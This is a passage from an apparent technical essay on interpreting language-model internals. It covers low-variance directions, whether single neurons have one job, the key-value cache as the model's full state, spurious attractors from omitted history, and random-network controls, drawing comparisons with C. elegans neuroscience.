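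The model had to choose and name an item from a category, such as sports. Before it answered, the researchers swapped its choice for another item. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the small part for the swap, and in 5% when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size. They had selected the word directions for their effect on words, so their larger effect here isn't surprising. But a researcher who ranked directions by variance would have kept the remainder.

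A direction can also look unimportant because the network barely amplifies it. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied the last step of ten open models, where a matrix turns the final state into a score for every token. Xu changed the state along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

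This is possible because most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same change to the scores of two very unlikely tokens barely changes the prediction. But the weakly amplified directions changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47% to 68% of documents, so the average effect depends heavily on a minority of texts.

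The problem also occurs in biological networks. *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information* reports a similar separation in brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. In the worm, the leading component matches the crawling command partly because so many neurons share that command, but an agent's decisions may not be shared so widely. Before trusting a switching model, researchers should check whether the components they discarded improve predictions of the agent's next action.

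### How many neurons have one job?

For several years, many interpretability researchers thought single neurons were the wrong units to study. Bricken and colleagues described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In their largest version, the list had 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons.

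They also showed that neurons can mix concepts without superposition. Suppose four equally common concepts each predict a different next token, and a network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one concept, the network predicts that concept's token perfectly but assigns equal probability to the other three tokens when the neuron is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two concepts, the network always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron.

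In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some apparent mixtures make sense in light of how they developed. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

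The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron whose positive and negative activations have unrelated jobs would count as two clean poles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, so it looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts if only its activations are considered. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

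That result is compatible with the older one. Bricken and colleagues' example concerns the texts that activate a neuron, and a neuron that is active in four kinds of text may add something useful to all of them. A neuron could also pass the test while contributing to unrelated computations, as long as it did so at different moments. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a single fact usually takes many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

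Other studies also support starting with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found some neurons that do mix concepts.

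If these results hold up, they would make a fitted model of an AI agent easier to test. Suppose a switching model's main component has direction v. A neuron that adds the vector w when its activation is 1 moves the state along v by

activation × (w · v).

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a w · v of 0.1 contributes 0.4 along v. Researchers could list the neurons that contribute most as the agent enters a regime, read their descriptions, and switch them off. This would resemble tracing the worm's component to the neurons AVA and AVB. Attention also adds to the residual stream, so neurons would give only part of the explanation.

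### Readable neurons can still need many dimensions

A small dynamical model could describe a network poorly even if the role of every neuron is clear. If 1,000 neurons each had one job and were all active independently and equally often, each principal component would explain only 0.1% of the variance. If one signal drove all 1,000 neurons instead, a single component would be enough to describe them, whether or not anyone could explain what the signal meant.

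Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the model they tested, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token, and the next token may use different ones, so such measurements don't suggest that a model needs only a handful of dimensions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. None of these counts is a measure of dimension, because many active neurons could follow a few shared signals. Someone would have to fit a dynamical model to find out.

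Biologists have identified all 302 neurons in C. elegans, but modellers still disagree about whether its crawling has attractors. About a third of the neurons that encode behaviour encode more than one kind of behaviour. The advantage of worm neurons is that the same ones recur from animal to animal.

### What the next token depends on

In a transformer, even the complete residual vector at the latest token is only a small part of the state. The key-value cache holds a key and a value from every layer for each earlier token. Attention compares the current token with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. Pakniyat (2026), which describes tool-using agents as switching between two modes, proves that the cache is an exact internal state. The proof relies on the fact that later tokens never change the keys and values stored for earlier ones.

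Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give the size of this cache for a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Each token adds

2 × 34 layers × 4 heads × 256 = 69,632

numbers, where the 2 stands for keys and values. After 1,000 tokens the cache holds about 70 million numbers. The residual vector at the last token has 2,560, and a switching model that keeps 40 components uses 40.

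Qasim and colleagues show that the residual vectors of all the tokens so far, taken at any one layer, determine the next-token probabilities. Despite their title, they don't show that the last vector alone is enough. When they discarded the cache and recomputed it, six models produced exactly the same text. At the first layer, the residual vectors are little more than the tokens themselves, so for a model that nobody has tampered with, the full text is also a complete state.

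*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes text generation as a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. This is correct if the state is the whole cache, which grows with the text, but it does not justify making the same assumption when each sentence is represented by a single vector.

A complete state may also be too large to be informative. Pakniyat points out that if a model uses only a fixed number of recent tokens and always picks the most likely next one, its text must eventually repeat in a cycle. This is because only a finite number of texts fit in the window. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, that number is about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, so we can't infer whether a text of ordinary length will repeat.

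### A second valley made of old text

Leaving out the history can create attractors that don't exist, much as recording too few neurons can. Suppose a model's activity follows

zₜ₊₁ = 0.5zₜ + m,

where m is 1 if the opening instruction told the model to be cautious and −1 if it told the model to be bold. The model rereads that instruction at every step. Activity settles at 2 in cautious conversations and at −2 in bold ones. A researcher who records only z and pools the conversations sees two clusters, each of which attracts nearby states, and a switching model will fit them with two very persistent regimes.

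Pushing the activity to a new value reveals the mistake. If someone moves it from 2 to −2 in a cautious conversation, the next values are 0, 1 and 1.5, and it returns to 2. If there were a second valley at −2, the activity would stay there, like a ball pushed from one valley floor to the other. That conversation had no second valley, because the old instruction kept returning the activity to 2.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows how much distant text can affect a model's hidden state. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of matching brackets, where a closing bracket may belong to an opening one far back. They measured how much the hidden state still varied after accounting for the task and the last three characters. Nearly all the variation remained at positions that required a distant match, and hardly any remained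 elsewhere. When each character depended on at most the previous ten, a ten-character window was enough to account for the variation.

Researchers can check whether one vector per sentence is an adequate state for their purpose. They can add the vectors of several earlier sentences to the model, as Brennan and Proekt did with earlier moments of worm activity, and see whether the forecasts improve on new text. They can also look for pairs of passages that reach nearly the same vector after different sequences of earlier vectors. If the next vectors are far apart even after controlling for random word choices, the missing history matters.

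The cache also complicates perturbation tests. A push at one token changes the keys and values that later layers store for it, and the model can use these when processing subsequent tokens, after the push has ended. The latest vector may therefore look normal while the cache still holds a trace of the push. To find out what sustains a changed behaviour, researchers could let the model write a few sentences after the push, then rebuild the cache from the text alone. If the behaviour stops, the stored trace was sustaining it, but if it continues, the new sentences are enough to sustain it.

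Recurrent agents avoid this problem, because their hidden state holds everything they remember.

### Exact repeats and impossible experiments

Artificial networks allow experiments that are impossible in worms. Researchers can record every number in the network, whereas Kato and colleagues missed many of the neurons in the worm's head. They can also run the network twice with the same text, random seed, and software and hardware settings, changing one number in the second run, so any difference between the runs comes from that change.

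A worm never responds in exactly the same way twice, so researchers have to average its responses over many trials. Suppose a stimulus changes a neuron's activity by one-tenth of the usual variation between trials. Measuring that change with a standard error one-quarter its size takes about 1,600 trials, or more than 13 hours at Randi and colleagues' rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds. In an artificial network, two runs, one with the intervention and one without, give the exact effect for one text. Researchers then only have to measure how much the effect varies between texts.

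Researchers can also hold part of a network fixed while the rest keeps running. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this method to explain why swapping the remainder had worked 5% of the time. It repeats those successful swaps while fixing the relevant word directions at their usual values, at every token and in every layer. The effect vanished, so the remainder had been acting through the word directions. The equivalent experiment in a worm would be to stimulate RIM while forcing AVA to follow the course it would have taken without the stimulation.

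With this much access, researchers can also easily find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some brain regions seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

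Switching models need the same control. Researchers could feed the recorded chains of reasoning to an untrained copy of the language model and repeat the whole analysis. If the untrained copy has equally persistent regimes, the persistence probably comes from the text.
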